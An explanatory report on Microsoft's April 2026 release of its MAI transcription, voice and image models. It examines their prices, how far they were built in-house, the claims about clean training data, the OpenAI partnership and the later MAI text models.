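# Microsoft's April 2026 MAI Models: The Launch, the Prices and the OpenAI Partnership

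## Microsoft, OpenAI and the release of 2 April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Microsoft released three artificial intelligence models of its own to software developers. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns speech into text, MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, and MAI-Image-2 makes pictures from written descriptions. MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division that builds the models. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, earlier co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection.

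Until then, Microsoft had relied mostly on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its AI. The two companies have worked together since 2019, and Microsoft based much of its AI business on OpenAI's models before adding models from Anthropic, a rival developer, as GeekWire reported in June 2026. Microsoft was also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A Microsoft model that does the same job as an OpenAI model therefore competes with a company that Microsoft partly owns and whose products it sells.

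### How companies sell AI models

An AI model is a program that developers train on many examples, such as recordings paired with transcripts, rather than write rule by rule. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is close to the right answer. Running the finished model takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Few customers own enough of these, so most rent access to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

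They do so through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to send a request to another and get an answer back. For example, the maker of a dictation app can send a recording to Microsoft's servers through an API and receive the transcript. Microsoft bills the app's maker, and the person dictating never deals with Microsoft.

Microsoft rents out computing power over the internet under the name Azure. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the largest companies in this cloud business and are known as hyperscalers. Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where developers find AI models and build applications with them. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as well as Microsoft's own. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, which it sells to consumers and businesses and builds into other software. Microsoft can earn money from an MAI model by charging outsiders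 to use it in Foundry, or save money by running it in Copilot in place of another company's model.

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, speech or images. The billing unit depends on the modality. Providers bill transcription by the length of the audio and synthetic speech by the number of characters read aloud. They often bill text and images by the token, a small unit of data. In English prose, a token is typically a short word or part of a longer one, and an image counts as some number of tokens.

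### Three ties between the two companies

Microsoft's oldest tie to OpenAI is financial. By 31 March 2026, Microsoft had committed $13 billion in total and paid in $11.8 billion of that, according to its quarterly report. News reports commonly put the investment at "over $13 billion". The "over" may date from late 2024, when Microsoft first disclosed the commitment and GeekWire pointed out that the figure left out a further $750 million that Microsoft had reportedly just invested. The $13 billion figure is safer because Microsoft still gave it as the total in its 2026 report.

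In return Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI on an "as-converted" basis, which treats every investor's holding as if it had already become ordinary shares. OpenAI (2025), in a joint announcement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, valued the stake at roughly $135 billion. According to the same announcement, OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which let it put them into Copilot and sell access to them on Azure.

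This was still the position on the day of the launch. Before then, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it and Microsoft had issued another joint statement confirming that the licence remained exclusive and the October terms stood. They amended those terms on 27 April 2026, and among other changes Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive.

### From Suleyman's arrival to the launch

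Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, created Microsoft AI on 19 March 2024, when Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, joined Microsoft with several colleagues. In his memo to staff, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024), he gave the new organisation Copilot, the company's other consumer AI products and the research for them. Suleyman also took over the teams for the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, while another executive, Rajesh Jha, kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version for office work. Microsoft AI did not begin as a laboratory meant to rival OpenAI, and Nadella made clear that Microsoft would keep building its products on OpenAI's models.

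The aim had widened by 6 November 2025, when Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead with Simonyan as chief scientist. "Superintelligence" has no settled definition; Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* defined both it and artificial general intelligence as AI that can equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. The contract revision of the previous month had removed limits on Microsoft's freedom to pursue such systems alone. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that the division had been working on "self-sufficiency" for about a year. But Microsoft had also been seeking to extend its early access to OpenAI's best models, and Suleyman described the result as the best of both, since Microsoft was free to build and could keep working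 with OpenAI.

Suleyman was cautious about timing in that round of interviews, and told Axios that the team would need "a good year or two" before it produced frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general systems of the day. The launch came less than five months later. (Some launch coverage dates the team to October 2025, which is when Suleyman says it formed; the public heard of it in November.)

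On 17 March 2026, Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) described Microsoft as in a hurry to improve the assistant and get more people to use it. The office version had 15 million paying users, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen different Copilots. Nadella merged the consumer and business sides of Copilot and put them under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI. Andreou would report to Nadella, with a secondary line to Suleyman.

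Suleyman kept responsibility for the models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, which contains Nadella's and Suleyman's memos to staff, records what Microsoft wanted from its own models two weeks before it put three of them on sale. Nadella named results on evaluations, "COGS reduction", and progress at the frontier for business customers. COGS is cost of goods sold, which includes the chips and power a provider uses to answer each request. Suleyman also wrote that in-house models, to be delivered over five years, would bring the savings Microsoft needed to serve AI at very large scale.

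The release came sixteen days after the reorganisation, too soon for the models to have resulted from it. In *Microsoft Releases AI Models for Transcription, Voice and Image Generation*, a Dow Jones report published on the day of the release, Cloonan (2026) noted that Copilot had not won users over as a clear alternative to ChatGPT and that Wall Street feared slower growth at Azure. Microsoft's shares had just had their worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis, according to VentureBeat, which published an interview with Suleyman alongside the launch.

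### The three models and their prices

Only one of the three models was new on 2 April. GeekWire reported that Microsoft introduced MAI-Transcribe-1 that day and made two existing models, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2, broadly available to developers for the first time. Other outlets did not make this clear. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026), for example, presented all three as new. The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* noted that MAI-Image-2 had appeared in March, when it entered the Arena.ai leaderboard, a public ranking of image generators, in third place.

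*Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft's post for developers, called the release a public preview (Moneypenny, 2026), which means that anyone may try the models before Microsoft declares them finished and fully supported. A separate test site, the MAI Playground, lets people try them without writing code, though at first only in the United States, according to TestingCatalog.

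MAI-Transcribe-1 handles 25 languages, which Microsoft chose because they are the most used in its own products. A university could use it to produce searchable transcripts of recorded lectures. At launch the model worked only on finished audio files of up to 200 megabytes. It could not yet transcribe live conversation or mark who was speaking, and VentureBeat listed both features as "coming soon". Moneypenny nonetheless included live captions for meetings and events, which require live transcription, among the model's uses.

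MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, so a publisher could use it to narrate an article. Microsoft said it generates a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU. Customers can pick a ready-made voice or have the model imitate a particular person's voice from a sample of about ten seconds. Because copied voices can be used for fraud, developers must get approval before creating one.

MAI-Image-2 generates images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from a text description. Microsoft highlighted the model's rendering of natural light, skin tones and legible lettering, and named the advertising group WPP as one of the first companies to use it at scale.

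The launch prices were as follows.

| Model | What Microsoft bills for | Launch price |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Audio transcribed | $0.36 per hour |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Text read aloud | $22 per million characters |
| MAI-Image-2 | Text in the request | $5 per million tokens |
| MAI-Image-2 | Images produced | $33 per million tokens |

These are list prices, and Moneypenny introduced each with "starts at". Microsoft revised its main announcement, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026), on 9 June, but the prices in the revised text match those that Moneypenny and the same-day press reports gave in April.

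At these rates, transcribing ten hours of recorded interviews costs $3.60, and turning a 500,000-character book, roughly a novel, into speech costs $11. Image output costs 3.3 cents per thousand tokens, but the price of one picture depends on how many tokens Microsoft counts it as, which cannot be determined from the price list alone. The text of a request to MAI-Image-2 adds at most 16 cents, for the maximum of 32,000 tokens, and usually far less, because most requests are a sentence or two.

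Microsoft presented seven newer models at its developer conference in June 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* followed in July.

### The claims to test

Besides saying that three models were on sale, Microsoft and the journalists who covered the launch made six claims that bear on what the release meant.

- Microsoft built the models in-house. VentureBeat wrote "entirely in-house", and Suleyman told the outlet that ten people had made the audio model and fewer than ten the image model.
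- The release was a step toward a full in-house stack, a set of Microsoft models for every modality its products need, text and reasoning included. Much of the press read it so. Suleyman promised state-of-the-art models "across all modalities", so that Microsoft could be "completely independent" if it ever had to be.
- The models were more accurate than their rivals. Nadella's post on the day called MAI-Transcribe-1 the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages, and for MAI-Image-2 Microsoft cited its top-three place on the Arena.ai leaderboard.
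- They were cheaper. Suleyman told VentureBeat that they would be the cheapest from any hyperscaler, naming Amazon and Google. The interview also contains a claim about Microsoft's own costs, that the transcription model needs half the GPUs of the leading competition.
- They were already at work in Microsoft's products. Moneypenny named Copilot, Bing, PowerPoint and Azure Speech, while VentureBeat and GeekWire wrote of tests and of a rollout under way in several of the products they covered.
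- The partnership with OpenAI stayed as it was. "Nothing's changing," Suleyman said, and added that the two companies would remain partners until at least 2032.

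## What "built in-house" meant for the three models

"In-house" can mean that a company's own employees made the model, whatever they started from. In the strict sense, it means they also trained all of its parameters themselves, without reusing another developer's parameters or training the model to imitate another developer's model. A company can come to offer an AI model in four ways, and only the first meets the strict definition.

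- Training from scratch: the developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them on data such as recordings, pictures or text.
- Distillation: the developer has an existing model produce answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. The new model's parameters are its own, but it owes part of its ability to the older one.
- Fine-tuning: the developer takes the parameters of a finished model and trains them a little further.
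- Licensing: the company runs someone else's finished model with permission, as Microsoft does when Copilot answers with an OpenAI model.

Microsoft's earlier models include examples of both middle cases. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft distilled its Phi family of language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models. It made MAI-DS-R1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are in-house only in the weak sense, even though MAI-DS-R1 has the MAI prefix, so the prefix proves little about the three models of April 2026. Whether those are in-house in a stronger sense depends on how Microsoft trained them, and it disclosed much more about one than about the other two.

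### Which of the three were new

| Model | First public release | Where people could first use it | Version date in Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | 28 August 2025 | Copilot Daily, Copilot Podcasts and Copilot Labs | 18 December 2025 |
| MAI-Image-2 | 19 March 2026 | MAI Playground | 20 February 2026 |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April 2026 | Foundry and MAI Playground | 23 January 2026 |

MAI-Voice-1 was first released in August 2025, seven months before the launch. Albergotti (2025) reported that release for Semafor in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, and Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* listed the Copilot features that already used the model. Developers probably got a different build in April, because Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1* page in the Foundry catalogue has a version date in December. The August release covered scenes with several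 speakers, while the catalogue page listed support for only one, with more to come "soon". The new feature on 2 April let customers create custom voices in Foundry.

MAI-Image-2 had already been out for two weeks when it reached Foundry on 2 April. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* announced that anyone could use the model in the MAI Playground and that selected customers, including WPP, could use it through an API. Microsoft's catalogue page, *MAI-Image-2* (2026), gives 2 April as the release date, which may be why some reporters thought the model was new.

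The Foundry version dates do not show when Microsoft finished a model. MAI-Image-2's date is in February, but its training ended in March, according to its model card. The January date on Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1* page does suggest that the model existed in some form more than two months before anyone outside Microsoft could use it.

MAI-Voice-1 came out before Suleyman's superintelligence team formed in October 2025, which contradicts a common description of the launch. The Next Web called the three models the team's first publicly released output, and VentureBeat called them its "opening salvo". Two weeks earlier, The Next Web (2026) had itself dated the voice model to August 2025. MAI-Image-2 has a better claim to being the team's first release, since Microsoft ended its March announcement by promising more from the superintelligence team. The Decoder's *Microsoft's superintelligence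 team ships MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image generator* accordingly called that model the team's first product. MAI-Transcribe-1 also came from the team, but it was not the first.

### The image model

The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Microsoft trained it with flow matching, in which developers mix a training picture with noise and have the model predict the change that leads from the noise toward the picture. After enough examples, the model can start from pure noise and follow its predictions to a new picture, with the text of the request guiding each step.

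The card gives the model's size as 10 to 50 billion parameters, excluding the "embedding" parameters that turn words into numbers. Microsoft could have been more exact, since Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* (2026) gives 20 billion for the model's June successor. Training for the earlier model ran from January to March 2026.

The best evidence that Microsoft did not fine-tune an existing model is in the same card, where it wrote "N/A" under "model dependencies", the field for naming any model that a developer has built on. This is Microsoft's own account, and the card does not identify the component that MAI-Image-2 uses to read requests. Developers often take this component from an existing language model, but "N/A" should mean that the one in MAI-Image-2 did not come from outside Microsoft.

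Distillation is harder to rule out because Microsoft used other models to prepare the training data. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) puts the collection at more than a billion captioned images. Many of the captions came from vision-language models, which generate text from images. Microsoft gives OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example and says that it captioned about 1,000 images, fewer than one in a million. The others were "Microsoft licensed or open-source models", and the summary doesn't give the number of captions they wrote.

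Training on such captions is not quite distillation, in which a new model learns to produce what an old one produced. MAI-Image-2 learned to produce pictures, and the captions described what each picture contained. GPT-4o could affect how well the model understands a request, but it did not supply pictures to imitate. Microsoft also made some artificial pictures, using open-source 3D software to render objects such as billboards with words on them, to teach the model to spell. On this evidence, MAI-Image-2 is probably in-house in the strict sense, though other companies' models helped to prepare its data.

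### The two audio models

Microsoft published far less about the audio models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) says the superintelligence team built the model in-house, but leaves out its architecture, size and training data. VentureBeat and The AI Economy's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) both reported that the model combines a bidirectional audio encoder with a text decoder.

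The encoder converts the recording into a series of numbers that represent its sounds. "Bidirectional" means that it interprets each moment using the audio before and after it. If a cough covers half a word, the rest of the sentence can help identify it. The decoder is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the words it has already written. An encoder that uses later audio suits finished recordings better than live speech, which is consistent with the model's limits at launch. Developers can work around this by cutting live audio into short pieces, as Microsoft suggests for captions.

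The AI Economy also reported that Microsoft trained MAI-Transcribe-1 on a mix of human-curated and machine-generated transcripts. The machine-generated ones matter more to the in-house claim than the captions do for MAI-Image-2, because transcripts are what a transcription model learns to produce, so training on another system's transcripts is a form of distillation. Whether MAI-Transcribe-1 is strictly in-house therefore depends on whose system generated them. Microsoft has not named that system. It could well have been Microsoft's own, since the company already sold a transcription service on Azure, but it could also have been a rival's or an open model such as OpenAI's Whisper.

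Microsoft has published almost nothing that could be used to test whether MAI-Voice-1 was built in-house. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) covers what the model does, its price and the steps for getting permission to copy a voice, including a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, but it gives no architecture, size or training data. Another Microsoft page mentions a "lightweight next-generation neural TTS architecture" (TTS means text to speech), which could describe many systems. The "licensed voices" in the card are the ready-made voices customers can choose from, and the phrase does not mean that Microsoft licensed the model. In 2025 Suleyman told Albergotti that his division had taken some of its training techniques from the open-source community. Using published methods is normal and does not make a model less in-house, though using another developer's parameters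 would.

Suleyman told VentureBeat that the team for "the audio model" had ten people and the image team had fewer than ten. The model cards do not give these figures. GeekWire took "the audio model" to mean MAI-Transcribe-1, so the ten should not be counted as the team for both audio models. Suleyman credited most of that model's gains in speed, efficiency and accuracy to its architecture and data. Neither figure can include everyone who contributed to the models. A separate Microsoft red team tested MAI-Image-2 for weaknesses over several rounds, and other people ran the computing clusters and negotiated for data. The figures are plausible as counts of the core researchers, but they do not show that ten people could have done the same outside Microsoft.

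### The "clean lineage" claim

On the source of the training data, Suleyman told VentureBeat that he and Nadella had discussed building "a clean lineage of models where the data is extremely clean". He contrasted this with open-source models whose developers, he said, had used data in "inappropriate ways". Suleyman's main launch announcement, as revised in June, does not mention lineage.

Businesses care about this because of copyright. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*, written for legal-technology professionals, cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, which moved toward final approval in May 2026. The court in that case had found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, but that storing pirated books to train models was not. Companies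 that buy AI now routinely ask suppliers to document their licences and to cover the cost if someone sues over a model's output. An advertising agency that uses generated pictures in a client's campaign, for example, would want these assurances.

"Clean" can mean that the owners licensed the data, or only that the developer filtered it and respected requests to stay out. For MAI-Image-2, the data summary supports the second meaning. Microsoft bought image collections under contracts with confidential terms, but it also gathered pictures from the open web between February 2024 and January 2026. It used Bingbot, the crawler that collects pages for its search engine. The sources included blogs, shops, image hosts and, especially prominently, a handful of large social platforms. Microsoft says that it used no data from its own customers and left out paywalled pages, known piracy sites and sites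 that had opted out, for example through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Asked whether the data included copyrighted material, Microsoft answered yes but mentioned only the collections it had obtained privately. Many photographs on social platforms are also under copyright, and owners do not grant a licence by failing to opt out.

Microsoft made a stronger claim about newer models in June, then narrowed it. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, wrote on 2 June that Microsoft had built the whole new family with "zero distillation" and that "we train from scratch". Six days later, Suleyman removed "zero distillation" and changed the other claim to "We train our reasoning models from scratch", which excludes image and audio models. The post still denies distilling from other laboratories. Microsoft AI repeated that denial in July, when describing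 the in-house models it had set out to build a year earlier. The July post does not mention MAI-Transcribe-1, but if the denial covers that model, the machine-made transcripts should have come from Microsoft's own systems.

The licensing claim changed as well. In the launch keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman promised a "commercially licenced data lineage" for the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, read the model's technical paper and found that Microsoft had trained it on a crawl of the public web, 794 billion pages after filtering, plus 24.2 billion from the open archive Common Crawl. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* objected that Microsoft's reliance on opt-outs leaves site owners to protect their own work. By August, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking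 1* had replaced "commercially licensed" with "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". This evidence doesn't directly concern the April models, but it is a reason not to assume that "clean" meant "licensed" in Suleyman's April interview.

Outsiders can check only a little of this. The model cards for the two audio models do not link to a data summary. In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the data summary for MAI-Image-2, giving it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness (AIAL, *MAI-Image-2*, 2026). The section on public datasets, where Microsoft names only Wikipedia as a source, scored about 30 percent for transparency. Website owners can look for Bingbot's visits in their server logs, but the same crawler serves both search and training, so a visit does not show that Microsoft trained on the page.

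Large customers can ask a supplier for more assurances than the public gets. ComplexDiscovery advises buyers to check whether the supplier will put its claims about data in the contract, whether its promise to cover legal costs still applies after the customer fine-tunes the model, and whether it can produce evidence of its licences on request.

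## The press reading: a push toward a full in-house stack

Much of the press treated the April release as part of a larger plan in which Microsoft would eventually make every kind of model its products use, although a company can build three models itself and still depend on a supplier for most of its AI.

A full in-house stack would have to include text and reasoning models as well as speech and image models. Text matters most for Microsoft because Copilot mostly reads and writes text. Someone who asks Copilot to summarise a contract or plan a meeting is using a general language model.

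The April coverage was mostly about models, but Microsoft sometimes uses "stack" more broadly. In its post on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI included its own chips and training software. Microsoft was far from having a full stack by that definition in 2026, since it trained its largest model of the year on Nvidia chips.

### What the April reports established and what they inferred

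The reports drew on the same few facts. Microsoft had put three models on sale, its revised contract with OpenAI let it develop advanced AI alone, and Suleyman had promised more models. The rest was interpretation, and some outlets inferred much more than others.

TechCrunch's fairly restrained report described Microsoft as building its own stack of models while keeping its ties to OpenAI. It also mistakenly called MAI-Image-2 a video model, though it makes only still images. Video would have been a fourth modality, so the error made the set of models look closer to complete than it was.

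VentureBeat called the release the "most concrete evidence yet" that Microsoft meant to compete with OpenAI and Google in developing models as well as distributing them. It had good grounds, because when it asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would build a language model to rival GPT, he said the company "absolutely" would deliver the best models in every modality. But VentureBeat warned that the three models did not do the general reasoning and writing behind Copilot, and that Suleyman had no record at Microsoft of solving that harder problem.

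The Next Web drew the broadest conclusion, with a headline that said Microsoft was building "an AI empire without OpenAI". The article itself was milder, saying that the partnership was not ending but that its premise, Microsoft's need for OpenAI, was "being quietly dismantled".

The Next Web's best evidence was the example of an automated telephone agent, which uses one model to turn the caller's speech into text, another to write a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud. The Next Web wrote that with MAI-Transcribe-1 and MAI-Voice-1, this whole pipeline could run without OpenAI's technology. But the model writing the reply was "a large language model of the customer's choosing", and in April Microsoft was not offering one of its own for the job. A customer would have had to choose one from OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer.

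The same gap appears in a later project. Microsoft AI's *Bringing Ode Poetry to life with MAI’s audio models* describes an app that asks people how they feel and recommends a poem. Microsoft names its own models for the listening and speaking but does not identify the model that handles the conversation in between.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) led with Microsoft's goal of building state-of-the-art models and treated the three releases as a step toward it. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," Suleyman told Bloomberg, and he gave 2027 as the date for reaching the state of the art in text, images and audio. This was more useful than most of the commentary because the date lets readers check whether Microsoft meets its goal.

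In its *First Take* (2026), published on 6 April, the research firm Gartner described Microsoft's ultimate goal as becoming "entirely self-sufficient" with frontier models for businesses that prefer a single supplier. It advised product leaders to spread their AI across several suppliers instead. Gartner presented the goal as settled, though Suleyman's own statement of it included a condition.

### The argument, step by step

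The reports rarely set out their reasoning in full. It amounts to an argument with three premises.

1. The three models are Microsoft's own.
2. They do work that Microsoft previously bought from other companies.
3. Microsoft says that it will follow them with models in every modality.
4. Therefore Microsoft is building a full in-house stack.

Microsoft has disclosed too little to show that it trained the two audio models without help from another developer's system, so the claim that the models are its own is open to doubt. This doubt weakens the in-house claim more than it weakens this argument, because a stack protects Microsoft if no other company can withdraw the models or charge for each use. Even if an outside system wrote some of the transcripts used to train MAI-Transcribe-1, Microsoft can now run the model without that system.

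The claim about bought-in work is weaker, at least for speech. Microsoft already sold its own transcription service, and Suleyman said in the launch announcement that MAI-Transcribe-1 was 2.5 times faster than that service, which he called "Azure Fast". For customers of that service, the new model replaced an older Microsoft product. VentureBeat allowed for this when it wrote that Microsoft intended to replace "third-party or older internal models".

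Images are a better example. In July, Microsoft AI reported that a successor to MAI-Image-2 had cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84 percent compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The comparison suggests that PowerPoint had a use for OpenAI's model, but it does not establish that Microsoft had been running GPT-Image-2 there. The April evidence supports only the claim that Microsoft's models could do some work that the company would otherwise have bought, and some that it already did itself.

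Microsoft promised more models, but companies often drop plans they have announced. In April, Suleyman himself placed Microsoft's work in the "mid-class range" and said that computing on the scale of the leading laboratories was still 12 to 18 months off, which would mean between April and October 2027. The Next Web reported that frontier-class language models would take another year or two.

Microsoft also seemed to be spending on the plan. In March it had hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, for the superintelligence team. Speaking to VentureBeat from Miami, where the team was meeting, Suleyman described Nadella flying in to present a roadmap for the next two to four years, including the computing power it would require. A company that wanted only cheaper transcription would have little need for any of this, though it doesn't guarantee a good language model.

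The most serious objection to the conclusion is that none of the three models was a general language model, which is the most expensive part of the stack and the part for which Microsoft relied most on OpenAI. Success with the other parts is little evidence that Microsoft can build a competitive one. Transcription is a narrow task with a right answer for nearly every recording, and a team of ten can build a good model for it. A general language model has to write, plan and use software on almost any subject, and VentureBeat rightly said that building a competitive one involves data and computing costs of a different order of magnitude.

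A simpler explanation for the release is that Microsoft may have decided to build cheap models for narrow tasks and keep using OpenAI's for everything difficult. It had a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so this plan would have been reasonable, and it would have produced the same three models.

However, Microsoft had already tried to build a language model. It announced MAI-1 together with MAI-Voice-1 in August 2025, and trained MAI-1 on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Lockwood's technical reference page, *mai 1*. Microsoft would be unlikely to invest that much if it were content to license text models from others. MAI-1 was not part of the April release, which suggests that Microsoft did not yet have a text model it wanted to release alongside the other three.

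The models were therefore modest evidence that Microsoft was pushing toward a full in-house stack. Suleyman's direct answer about language models was better evidence. The product announcement alone gave little reason to prefer the press reading to the simpler explanation.

### Self-sufficiency, independence and separation

Journalists used several words for Microsoft's aim as if they meant the same thing. A hospital's power supply can illustrate the differences. A hospital with enough generators to power every ward is self-sufficient in electricity. If the grid fails and the hospital runs on its generators, it is operating independently. If it cancels its contract with the power company, it has separated from the grid. Most hospitals want the generators but also want to keep the contract.

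Speaking to VentureBeat about the generators, Suleyman said the mission was to ensure that "if Microsoft ever needs it" the company could supply the best models itself and "be completely independent". VentureBeat quoted the sentence in full, but its subheading left out the condition and said only that Microsoft "plans to be 'completely independent'". The Next Web's headline went further and described something close to separation, although Suleyman had said in the same round of interviews that nothing was changing in the partnership.

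Microsoft had ordinary business reasons to want a fallback. Gartner pointed out in April that OpenAI also works with Microsoft's competitors. In June, GeekWire noted that OpenAI, one of Microsoft's two main suppliers, was growing closer to Amazon, and that Amazon and Google had invested in the other, Anthropic. But Microsoft had announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic the year before, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were preparing to separate from outside developers.

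In July, Suleyman argued more generally for having a fallback. He wrote for Microsoft AI that a business could lose any model it depends on because of a security incident, a disagreement over business or policy, or a geopolitical shift, so every model in a product should be "substitutable". This reasoning supports being able to replace OpenAI's models, but it equally supports not depending only on Microsoft's, which is much the same advice Gartner had given its clients.

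In another July post, Microsoft AI stated a more ambitious goal, "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models". Taken literally, this would end the use of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own software, although Microsoft could still sell them to others through Foundry. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi, who by then led the superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency in more measured terms, as a long-term mission.

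### The seven models of June 2026

Two months after the launch, Microsoft filled the largest gap in the set. Suleyman announced seven models at its Build conference on 2 June: new versions of the three from April, two cheaper variants called Flash, and two models that work mainly with text. The text models are MAI-Code-1-Flash, which writes software, and MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. MAI-Voice-2-Flash was still "coming soon".

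MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them for each token. According to Lockwood, it has 512 experts and uses eight at a time. It has about a trillion parameters, but only 35 billion are active for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active number largely determines how much computation each token takes. Microsoft called the model "medium-sized".

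Microsoft AI reported three main results:

- On SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
- On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 problems and 94.5 percent on those of 2026.
- In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model.

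These are good results for a first reasoning model, but they do not put it at the frontier. Microsoft took its rivals' scores on the public tests from the rivals' own publications, and differences in how each company runs a test can move a score by several points. The AIME results are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish strong models. GeekWire described the blind comparison as a draw, so the raters' preference was probably slight. Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Foundry already offered.

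Access to MAI-Thinking-1 was also limited at first to a private preview for customers that Microsoft selected, and the public preview came in August. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* concluded that Microsoft had designed the model to compete on cost more than to rival the most powerful models, which fits the comparisons Microsoft itself chose.

The June release also helps explain a boast Suleyman made to VentureBeat in April: "We're now a top three lab just under OpenAI and Gemini." This was wrong as a general ranking of AI laboratories, because it left out Anthropic and because Microsoft had no language model on sale that could compete with those of any of the three. The claim closely matches the Arena.ai leaderboard for image generators, where MAI-Image-2 had entered in third place behind models from Google and OpenAI. Suleyman was probably applying that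 image result to the whole laboratory.

By June his account had changed. He told Semafor that Microsoft had matched the best models of a few months earlier and had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up", which implies that it was not yet among the leaders. The results for MAI-Thinking-1 support this statement rather than his earlier one.

### Text models after June

Microsoft next developed specialised text models. Its coding model is small for its kind, with 5 billion active parameters out of 137 billion, according to Willison. Microsoft trained a copy of it further on spreadsheet tasks in a simulated version of Excel, rewarding it for completing them. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that users rated this model on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common Excel tasks, and that it runs on older, cheaper GPUs.

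The phrase "most common tasks" matters because a small model can learn to build a chart or repair a formula as well as a large one can, and these requests make up much of what people ask for. A frontier model is worth its price for unusual requests. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft began moving some, but not all, app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own.

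MDASH, Microsoft's system of AI agents that searches code for flaws an attacker could use, divides its work between Microsoft's and OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to handle up to 90 percent of the tasks and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the 10 percent that were exceptionally hard. Microsoft said this combination cost half as much as its previous best, which used only OpenAI models. The change made Microsoft partly self-sufficient. If OpenAI's models had become unavailable that month, MDASH could have continued with most of its work but struggled with the hardest tasks, which matter most.

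To do the hardest tasks itself, Microsoft needed a much larger model. Microsoft AI (2026) announced one, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, about twice as many as it had used for the base of MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but the model still needed post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that Microsoft gave no release date, price or public test results.

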